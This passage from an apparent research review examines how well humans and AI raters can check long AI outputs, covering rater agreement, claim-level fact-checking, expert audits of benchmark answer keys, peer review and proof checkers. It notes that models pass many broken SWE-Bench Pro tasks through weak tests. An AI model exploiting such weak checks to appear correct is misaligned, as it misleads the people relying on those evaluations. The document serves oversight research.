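Clarity was the exception among the five qualities, with an alpha of only 0.32. Clarity is a vague criterion, so the experts may have meant different things by it. The answers may also have been so similar in clarity that small differences between the experts outweighed the differences between answers. On the full benchmark, with the same underlying model, AI raters gave the six systems average clarity scores between 14.6 and 16.8 out of 20, while their average correctness scores ranged from 7.8 to 12.2.

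Measured agreement on qualities like this also depends on how researchers count ties. Itzhak and colleagues also asked their students which answer was better on each of seven qualities, including tone, clarity and mental effort. Even on the original prompts, two students gave the same verdict only 54.5% of the time across all seven. When the researchers left out cases where either student had declared a tie, agreement was 78.9%.

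None of these studies varies length alone. To do so, researchers would need to write short and long versions of each pair of answers to the same questions, keeping the difference in quality and the rule for ties the same. They would also need to give some raters a fixed time and others as long as they wanted, to separate the effect of length from the effect of time pressure. The difference in quality would still be hard to keep constant, because a longer answer usually contains more to like and dislike. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting the same errors in both versions, but this would test only whether people notice errors.

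### Taste or error?

Some disagreement comes from taste rather than error, as was probably the case in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories by AI models and chose the better one in each pair, with no ties allowed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.070, which means two readers agreed on roughly 54% of pairs.

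Careless reading is unlikely to explain the low agreement, because careless readers would have chosen the two kinds of model about equally often. One reader preferred the story from the reasoning model (a model trained to work through problems before answering) in 80% of 60 pairs, which guessing would almost never produce, and another did so in 37%. The paper attributes the disagreement to taste and to stories of similar quality. An earlier study used the same criteria on stories that differed more in quality, and its ratings were more reliable.

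Hwang and colleagues found signs that taste also affects how experts judge research reports. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims. Two such experts can agree about every fact in two reports and still prefer different ones.

The researchers also asked experts to reconsider 151 cases in which they and the AI rater had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. The experts could keep their answer, switch, or call the difference subjective. They kept their answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. This suggests that the experts weren't firmly committed to many of their original judgments. It doesn't prove that those judgments were mistakes, because some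 of the experts who switched may have given in to a persuasive explanation.

Asking the same person twice is a better way to separate taste from noise, because people's tastes rarely change in a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who judged pairs of chat answers again after three days repeated 68% of their choices. A person who has a steady preference and reports it correctly 80% of the time would repeat 68% of their choices (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two people with identical tastes and the same error rate would also agree 68% of the time, so two raters can have this level of agreement without differing in taste.

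In response, the researchers tested their models only on the 291 pairs where a rater had called one answer much better, out of 673 where a rater had picked a winner. This is reasonable for a clean test, but it removes the close calls, so a developer who does the same will have data that make the raters look more reliable than they were.

Adding raters corrects only for random mistakes. If raters disagree because they want different things, adding more only shows how many people hold each preference, and a model trained on the average may suit neither group.

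### From disagreement to accuracy

When questions have a right answer, disagreement between raters limits how accurate they can be. Two raters who give different verdicts can't both be right, so if they agree on a share a of the items, their average accuracy can't exceed (1 + a) / 2. The maximum is 92% at 84% agreement and 77.5% at 55% agreement. This holds even if the raters' errors are correlated or they can declare ties.

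When a question has a right answer, a fall in agreement among raters is evidence of trouble because it lowers the best accuracy they could have. It doesn't show that their actual accuracy fell by the same amount, or at all, since they may already have been well below that maximum. This limit doesn't apply to matters of taste.

Raters who agree as often on long reports as on short ones may still be unreliable, because they may all be judging the long ones by the same surface cues. To find out, a developer would need to test them on long reports whose errors are known.

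## Can people tell whether a long answer is true?

People can't reliably tell whether a long answer is true if they have to find the evidence themselves. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check long research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among those to be checked. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. People do much better when they are given the passage that settles a claim, so finding evidence seems to be harder than judging it.

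### From a long answer to a score

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so a single verdict on it isn't very informative. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common alternative. A checker splits the answer into atomic claims (statements that each hold one fact and make sense alone), looks for evidence on each claim, labels it, and combines the labels into a score.

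The invented sentence "Ana Reyes, a Chilean chemist, won a national science prize in 1994" contains at least four claims: that Reyes is Chilean, is a chemist, won the prize, and won it in 1994. Splitting a sentence into claims matters because some can be right and others wrong. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote in early 2023, the average sentence contained 4.4 claims, and 40% of sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

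Min and colleagues asked three models for biographies of 183 people. A language model proposed a list of claims for each biography, and freelancers corrected the list. Other freelancers then looked up each claim in the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. An answer's score is the share of its claims that the source supports:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A

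Here y is the answer, A is its list of atomic claims, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the source. The bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

Two freelancers gave the same label 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. That is high, but this was an easy version of the task because most of the evidence was on one known page. Even so, when the researchers re-examined 30 claims that freelancers had marked as unsupported in PerplexityAI's biographies, they found that three of the labels were wrong. For seven of the 30 claims, a checker had to read a whole page, usually because the only sign of an error was that the supposed fact was missing from Wikipedia.

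All three models also made more errors toward the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that models tend to start with well-known facts, and that early errors lead to later ones. De Langis and colleagues found that raters read the end of an answer least.

### Combining the labels

The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions reasonably well, but many other long answers don't.

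The easiest assumption to fault is that every claim carries equal weight. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces JSFactCheckBench, a set of 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One question was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. A model answered that there is normally a fee, which is false, and added the correct number to call. On those two claims alone, the answer would score 50%, although it gets the question wrong. Only a quarter of the 1,913 claims directly answered the question asked.

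Claims that nobody can settle are another problem. The checkers on this project found evidence for 929 claims and against 250, but couldn't settle another 559. (The rest weren't checkable statements.) The same labels give the models an accuracy of 79% if we leave out the unsettled claims and 53% if we count them as unsupported, as FActScore would.

A developer could also count the answers that contain any false claim. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used an AI rater to check answers to 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. The rater marked an average of 4.3% of the claims in Claude Opus 4.7's answers as false, but 41.1% of the answers had at least one such claim. The larger figure would matter more to readers who need every detail to be right.

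An average can be accurate even when many of the labels behind it are wrong, if the errors are noise rather than bias. Checking by hand was expensive, so Min and colleagues also tried AI raters. ChatGPT was the best at judging single claims, but most of its mistakes were in accepting unsupported claims, and its scores for two of the three models were 5 to 7 points too high. A smaller model, combined with a statistical check, made more mistakes on single claims, but they ran in both directions, and its scores for those two models were within 1.4 points of the human figures.

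FActScore also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by saying less. One biography of Mary I of England described her removal from the line of succession but not how she got back into it and became queen. Even if every sentence in it were accurate, a reader would miss a central part of the story.

### True facts, false biography

Splitting an answer into separate claims can hide errors in how the claims fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a model's biography of Dick Hanley, which says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football coach of the same name. The biography describes someone who never existed but still gets a perfect FActScore.

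To measure how often this happens, they collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave models passages about those people and asked for biographies. Three freelancers then scored 300 of the biographies in two ways. The ordinary method accepted a claim if any page supported it. The stricter method grouped all the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checked the group against that person's page.

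| Model | Claims checked separately | Claims checked as one person's |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 (13B) | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 94.8% | 78.4% |

About one in six of Llama's claims passed the ordinary check but failed the stricter one. Llama ranked above Tulu on the ordinary check but below it on the stricter one. These were 2023 models, and Chiang and Lee chose names likely to cause confusion, so the gap would be smaller for most biographies. However, a better model doesn't remove the weakness, because it is in the method of checking.

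The stricter method fixes only mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee point out that it would miss a false "because". For example, it would accept "Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain", since both facts are true. Research reports contain many less obvious links of this kind, such as a claim that a policy worked because one number rose after it started. Splitting a report into separate claims removes these links, so a checker who sees only the list can't judge them.

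### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Huang and colleagues had people check whole sentences with the full report in front of them. A sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it lacked support. Checkers also had to consider the wider literature, because a sentence could match its citation even though the cited paper was outdated or disputed.

The researchers tried to give the specialists good conditions for checking the reports. They recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health, control theory and environmental engineering. Each student wrote six research questions in their own area, and AI systems produced a report on each question. The students then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. They earned about $30 an hour and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. Because a report can contain hundreds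 of claims, the researchers sampled about 40 from each, favoring those that were important or looked likely to be wrong.

The main test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, and 143 of these were hidden tests. For 120 of the tests, the researchers had altered a real sentence to make it false. In one, they swapped the names of two papers, so each was credited with the other's finding. In another, they changed the share of bacterial cells carrying a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one factor in language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. The other 23 tests were true, narrow claims with citations that supported them.

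The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%) and reported high confidence in their answers. If we treat every label as either supported or unsupported, 120 of the claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes. They therefore accepted at least 33 of the false claims, if they wrongly rejected all 23 true ones, and at most 56, if they rejected none of them. Their rate of false approval (accepting flawed work as correct) was between 28% and 47%.

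The 60.8% probably understates how often specialists are right about ordinary claims. Among the test-set claims that the researchers hadn't falsified, 27% were unsupported. If the specialists correctly accepted nine in ten true claims, they caught about 55% of the false ones. At those rates, they would be right about 81% of the time on a set with that share of unsupported claims, but would still miss nearly half of the errors. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, although the researchers modeled theirs on mistakes they had seen in real reports.

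The study is also small. If each specialist checked three reports, as the design required, only five people checked the 15 reports. Nearly all of the hidden claims were sound, however. When the researchers later revealed these claims, the specialists accepted the official answer for 99.3% of them.

### Who corrected whom

Huang and colleagues then changed the specialists' job to reviewing disputed labels, in a procedure called audit-then-score. An AI rater checks the same claims by searching the literature. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits that verdict with supporting evidence. The specialist compares the case for each and changes the label only if the AI rater's case is stronger. After this audit, the researchers score the AI rater against the revised labels.

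The researchers ran three rounds of audits, each with a stronger AI rater. The specialists were told that both they and the AI could be wrong, but not how good the AI raters were. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9% (130 of the 143 claims).

A table in the paper shows how this happened. The proportions match the first audit.

| Specialist alone | AI rater | Specialist after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
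|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

We can calculate from these rows that the AI rater alone was right on 72.7% of the hidden claims. It was more accurate than the unaided specialists, but less accurate than the specialists who had seen its evidence. The specialists did not simply defer to it. They disagreed with the AI rater on 63 claims and ended up right on 51 of them (81%). They switched to its answer 80% of the time when it was right and kept their own 83% of the time when it was wrong.

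The fourth row shows the procedure's main weakness. On 16 claims, both the specialist and the AI rater were wrong. An audit starts only when the two disagree, so nobody rechecked these claims in that round. Even perfect judgment on every dispute would have raised accuracy only to 88.8%. Later AI raters raised accuracy above that limit by disagreeing with some of the wrong labels the first rater had accepted.

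The rise to 90.9% therefore doesn't measure human skill alone. The AI raters improved each round, and the specialists returned to reports they already knew. No comparison group spent the extra time rechecking claims without AI help, so we can't tell how much a second look alone would have achieved. Still, the result shows that people who miss an error on their own can often recognize it when someone sets out the evidence.

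The researchers' pilot suggests why working alone was so hard. A single difficult claim could take hours to check because the evidence was spread over several technical papers. Small mismatches in expertise made people slower and more error-prone. For example, someone who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report about models that retrieve documents. Adding a second checker helped less than expected, because checkers slightly outside their field tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. The researchers also saw attention fade over long sessions, but they give no measurements.

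### Finding evidence and judging it

Checking a claim is much easier when someone else has already found the evidence. In Krishna and colleagues' study of summaries, raters had the source text and judged 93% of the test clauses correctly. JSFactCheckBench shows a similar pattern for claims from the open web, although it measures agreement rather than accuracy.

For each claim in that project, a program searched the web and kept up to ten pages from a list of approved sites, such as government departments and newspapers. Three professional checkers then each read the question, the answer and the pages, and recorded a label and the passage they based it on. They spent about three minutes per claim. Later, two new people relabeled 50 of the claims using only the passage on which the original label was based. Both matched the original label on 47 of the 50 (94%).

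This tests only whether people read a passage the same way. If the original checker had missed a better source, the relabelers couldn't have known. The rule for combining the three checkers' labels also implies that they didn't always find the same evidence. If one checker found a passage that settled the claim and the others found nothing, that checker's label was used. This rule is sensible, but it means some labels rest on one person's search.

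Niwa and colleagues also made the search easier by leaving out PDF files, because reading documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much. That may be fine for a question about ambulance fees, but the evidence for a claim in a research report is often in a long PDF. Even with these restrictions, the checkers couldn't settle 29% of the claims. For almost all of those, they had pages to read, but the pages didn't contain the answer.

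### How strict is "true"?

Experts can also apply different standards to similar evidence. For *NewsBench*, specialists with fact-checking experience labeled about 300 claims from AI answers about the news as true or false. They knew the date of each answer and could use any outside source. Their agreement was only 0.39 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 80% if they called about a fifth of the claims false.

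Experts in the same project reached an alpha of 0.83 when they classified the type of source an answer cited, and 0.72 when they judged whether an answer was politically neutral. The tasks had different mixes of labels, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, agreement was lower on truth than on neutrality, which most people wouldn't expect. One likely reason is that the neutrality raters followed a detailed flowchart, while the fact-checkers had to decide for themselves how much evidence was enough.

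Wilde and colleagues also recorded the experts' reasoning and found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could know of the same government statements and still disagree about whether those governments count as "most".

Studies have different rules for judging a claim when nobody can find evidence for or against it. Raters following the *FACTSCORE* instructions would mark it as not supported. Huang and colleagues would call it inconclusive and count it as unsupported in their main results. Niwa and colleagues have a separate label for it. It would count as true under the *NewsBench* rule, which was to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it. Accuracy figures from these studies therefore depend partly on what the researchers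 meant by "true".

Some of the experts' labels in *NewsBench* were probably too lenient even by that rule. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI rater had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the AI rater was either right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one answer said that all restrictions on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. A person reading quickly can easily miss the difference between "all" and "most". The AI rater also wrongly rejected many sound claims.

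### AI raters with a search engine

Non-experts have also been less accurate than AI raters at judging long factual answers. Findeis and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers, mostly about five sentences long. When people didn't declare a tie, they picked the right answer 76.8% of the time. AI raters given the same pairs split each answer into claims, searched the web for each one, and used the results to choose the better answer. With GPT-4o, the AI raters were right about 80% of the time.

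That is a small lead on 100 pairs, though it would be larger if the humans' ties counted as guesses. Search and a longer instruction each helped. With a short instruction to pick the better answer, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time, and adding the search tools raised this to 81%. With a longer instruction that had it write its own answer first, it was right 78% of the time without search. Writing an answer first may help because it gives the rater something to compare the details with.

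AI raters have improved a lot since then, and when they disagree with human labels, the labels are now often wrong. Huang and colleagues took 200 sentences from ExpertQA, an older benchmark of models' answers, all of which experts had labeled definitely correct or definitely incorrect. Their AI rater disagreed with 90 of these labels. The researchers judged that 14 of those 90 sentences made no checkable claim. New experts rechecked 30 of the others without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the AI rater on 28.

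The new experts could use language models while checking, so they may have shared some of the AI rater's mistakes. The original benchmark also includes no reasons for its labels, so the disputes are hard to settle for certain. But 28 out of 30 is a lopsided result, and experts had been fully confident in the disputed labels.

### What it costs to check 100 claims

The studies above give enough detail to estimate the cost of checking a report with 100 claims. The *DeepFact* figures are based on the assumption that experts spread all of their 400-plus hours evenly over the benchmark's 944 claims, about 25 minutes per claim, and that each hour cost $30. The first check took 65.5% of the experts' time on the main test set, and the three audits took the rest.

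| How each claim is checked | Cost for 100 claims | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| A freelancer checks a biography against Wikipedia | $10–15 | 25–60 minutes |
| One professional reads web pages found in advance | $250 | 5 hours |
| Three professionals do the same | $750 | 15 hours |
| A specialist searches the literature alone | about $830 | 28 hours |
| A specialist does this, then audits three AI raters | about $1,270 | 42 hours |
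| The *DeepFact* AI rater works alone (GPT-4.1) | $116 | none |

Checking a research report costs about a hundred times as much as checking a biography with the same number of claims, mostly because finding and reading the evidence takes longer. For a forty-page report with 800 sentences, a specialist check with three rounds of audits would take about 340 hours and cost about $10,000. A human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, according to Lambert. No developer could check a large share of training data this carefully.

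The audits seem worth their cost. They added about 50% to the cost of the specialist's first check and raised accuracy on the hidden claims from 60.8% to 90.9%. Each round cost less than the last because there were fewer disputes to settle. When the researchers simulated settling only three-quarters of the disputes in each round, accuracy still reached 89.5%.

The AI rater is even cheaper, and it matched 83.4% of the benchmark's labels. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered its cost to $21 per 100 claims but also lowered its accuracy to 76.3%. These accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because the same AI rater helped revise the labels.

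A developer can also save money by checking only the claims that directly answer the question. If these are a quarter of all the claims, as in JSFactCheckBench, three professionals could check them for about $190. The rest of the report would go unchecked, but the errors that matter most to the reader are probably in that quarter.

When most claims are true, many of a checker's flags can be wrong even if the checker is 91% accurate. Suppose ten of 100 claims are false, and the checker is right 91% of the time on both true and false claims. It catches about nine of the ten errors but also wrongly flags about eight of the 90 true claims, so nearly half of its flags are mistakes.

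This problem gets worse as models improve. If one model makes false claims 1% of the time and another 4% of the time, this checker would report error rates of about 10% and 12%. The two models would look almost the same, even though the better one makes a quarter as many errors.

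## Do experts solve the problem?

Experts judge difficult work better than non-experts, and a developer can pay them to take their time. But they still miss many errors, and they often disagree about how good a long piece of work is.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields could use the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question, but they got only 34% right. Guessing would have given 25%, so time and web access did little to make up for not knowing the subject.

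The best model in that study scored 39%. Scale Labs, which helped build a harder successor, reports that frontier models now match or exceed human performance on GPQA. An expert who disagrees with a current model about a GPQA question can no longer assume the model is wrong.

GPQA tests whether people can answer questions, which is not quite the same as checking someone else's answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides datasets of long solutions with known errors, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban. On some of these datasets, experts were better at finding the errors than the best models of early 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so experts may no longer have that lead.

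### What ten hours would buy

One hopeful argument, from an online discussion about training models on very long inputs, is that a model already trained on plenty of human feedback on short tasks might need only about 1,000 good judgments to learn what people want on long ones. A budget of $2,000,000 would then provide $2,000 per judgment, enough to pay for about ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. A developer with 100 skilled employees could even give each judgment five days of one employee's time and finish all 1,000 in 50 working days.

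The arithmetic is right, and $2,000,000 is not much money for a leading laboratory. The weak point is the figure of 1,000, which is a guess. The person who made the argument knew of no good experiments on it.

Ten hours is enough to check many software tasks. METR, a group that tests what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing, an engineer could check such a task in five or six hours. But METR also found that this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. If checking time grows in proportion, 1,000 judgments that take 5,400 hours today would take 54,000 hours a year from now.

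Ten hours of expert time covers much less of a research report. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, and they took about 17 minutes per claim when working alone. At that speed, they could check about 36 claims in ten hours. Even at their lower pay of $30 an hour, $2,000 would cover about 240 claims, less than a third of what a forty-page report might contain.

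Finding experts may be harder than paying them. METR hires programmers to do its tasks so that it can time them, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. At METR's minimum of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for such tasks, since many would have to quit their jobs. Checking work is usually quicker than doing it, and there are a lot of software engineers. But some judgments need what Hwang and colleagues call deep experts, who know a topic from their own research. A narrow topic may have only a few dozen deep experts in the world.

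### Errors in the answer keys

Experts sometimes audit benchmarks written by other experts, and these audits show what the writers got wrong. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues collected 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields. Contributors had to show that frontier models got their questions wrong. Other experts then reviewed the questions, but they didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

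FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed mistakes in the chemistry and biology questions of Humanity's Last Exam when it tried its agents on them. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes its audit. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. The auditors objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

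Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. In one technique covered by the exam, a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. One question was what fraction of the drafts is accepted if the same model does both. The official answer was "less than 1", because the model may use different computing routines for the two roles and produce very slightly different numbers. In theory, however, the answer is exactly 1.

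Software benchmarks have a similar problem, except that their answer keys are tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and hidden tests check whether it works. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark came out in 2024. OpenAI later audited the problems that one of its models often failed and, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too.

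| Audit | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | Experts with literature search tools | Published evidence contradicts 29% of answers |
| Phan and colleagues | Their own exam | Further expert review | Experts dispute 15.4%, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health |
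| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | Outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, then in-house experts | 668 kept, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |
| OpenAI | 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified | At least six engineers per problem | 59.4% flawed |
| OpenAI | All 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | Automatic filter, then five engineers on each of 286 flagged tasks | 34.1% flawed |

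These percentages measure different things. The figure for biology, chemistry and health rises from 18% to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which accounts for much of the gap with FutureHouse's 29%. Many of the revisions in *HLE-Verified* corrected only the explanation or the notation, not the answer. Zhai and colleagues also used models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the corrections may still be biased toward the answers that models give.

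The audits also make experts look less accurate than they are, because of how developers choose the questions. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong. Models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly and never give the same wrong answers as the specialists on the other 50. If the developer keeps only the questions that models failed, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain. The benchmark then has an error rate of 21%, although the specialists got only 5% of their original answers wrong.

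The 59.4% has the same problem, since OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500 if none of the others were flawed. That is still more than the 5% to 10% the research group Epoch AI had estimated for the whole benchmark. Three engineers had approved each of the 82 problems that a later team judged to be seriously flawed.

Expert errors matter more as models improve. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The share of questions it missed, about 26%, is roughly the same as the share of answers that experts dispute, so the score alone isn't enough to tell how many of the misses were the model's fault. The exam's makers have released a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored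 68% on it, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026).

### Two committees, one paper

Peer review is probably the closest thing to expert feedback on long AI tasks. Several specialists read a technical paper and recommend whether to publish it. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, secretly sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Each committee normally had at least three reviewers, plus a more senior researcher who recommended a decision.

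Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees reached different verdicts on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1%, so Cohen's kappa was about 0.34. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 23.0% figure slightly understates the disagreement because it counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

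A smaller experiment at the 2014 conference gave nearly the same result, with different verdicts on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) adjusted the 2014 scores for how generous each reviewer was and estimated that about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share.

Individual reviewers disagree a lot at other conferences too. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one set of reviews favored one of two papers, a second set favored the same paper 61.0% of the time, excluding ties. Different people usually scored the two papers, so part of the disagreement comes from some reviewers being harsher than others.

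Some of this disagreement is taste, and some papers are borderline. After the 2021 experiment, senior reviewers commented on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of their responses, they said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they sided with their own committee, and in only 7% with the other. But in some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

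Reviewers may be better at recognizing bad papers than at ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between the review scores of 414 accepted papers and their later citation counts. Among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers have similar scores, which makes any correlation harder to find. Still, the pattern resembles what Hwang and colleagues found for AI research reports, where experts agreed much more often when one report was strong and the other weak.

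Planting errors in a paper measures reviewers' accuracy more directly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal read a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses. They found two on average, and 16% found none. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training courses improved their reviews only modestly.

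If three reviewers each found a quarter of the weaknesses independently, together they would find 58%. The actual share is probably lower because reviewers miss some of the same weaknesses.

### What maintainers notice

Experts can also find faults that automatic tests miss. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

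The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Many of their complaints were about quality, such as wordy code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. More seriously, some patches broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the problem that the user had reported.

These results don't show that models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism the way a human contributor normally would. The study also included no models newer than September 2025.

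METR measured the maintainers' inconsistency by giving them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The human patches changed about 17 lines of code on average, so experts can disagree about short work too. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, because the maintainers judged the average human patch to be 90% of the way to acceptable. They were also working without the projects' usual automatic checks, and a project's standards can change over the years.

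The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro noticed weak tests too. They judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete work through, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's AI-assisted review. The flaws also seem to help models as well as hurt them. Frontier models pass 80.3% of the tasks although about 30% are broken, so even if they pass every sound task, they must also pass at least a third of the broken ones.

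Overly strict tests cause the opposite error by rejecting solutions that work. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the problems had tests that required a particular implementation. For one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned. A maintainer would have no reason to reject a working solution just because its function had a different name.

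### What a proof checker leaves to people

In mathematics, a machine can take over the tiring work of checking each step. With a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes every definition and step in a formal language. A small core program tests the last step as strictly as the first and rejects the proof if any step fails. The NeurIPS committee that missed an incorrect proof would have caught it if the author had been required to write the proof in Lean.

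This matters more now that AI models produce difficult proofs quickly. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. Its models found the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP ≠ VNP means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. Both proofs came with Lean versions, so mathematicians can trust the reasoning without first reading all of it.

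People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. Lean will accept a proof that every whole number which is both even and odd is greater than a million, which is true only because there are no such numbers. A subtle mistake in a definition can make an impressive theorem just as empty. For VP ≠ VNP, an expert has to check that the formal definitions of the permanent, of a computation and of its length match the ones mathematicians use. If the definition of a computation left out some legitimate methods, a correct proof could still establish a weaker theorem. The expert should also confirm that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, which Lean can list, and neither check takes unusual stamina.

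Outside mathematics, success is much harder to define exactly. Software tests are an attempt to do this, and experienced engineers often get them wrong. Of the audited SWE-bench Verified problems, 35.5% had overly strict tests, and another 18.8% had tests for features that the task description didn't ask for. A market strategy or a literature review usually has no formal statement to check it against, so an expert has to read it.

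## Can people judge what an agent did over many steps?

People miss many of an agent's mistakes, even when the task is short. In three experiments published in 2026, reviewers missed between 46% and 86% of the faults. Yet 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems in one study relied primarily on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

### Reading the record or a summary of it

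A person reviewing an agent usually sees more than its final answer. Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent works in a web browser, shows its user the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots taken along the way.

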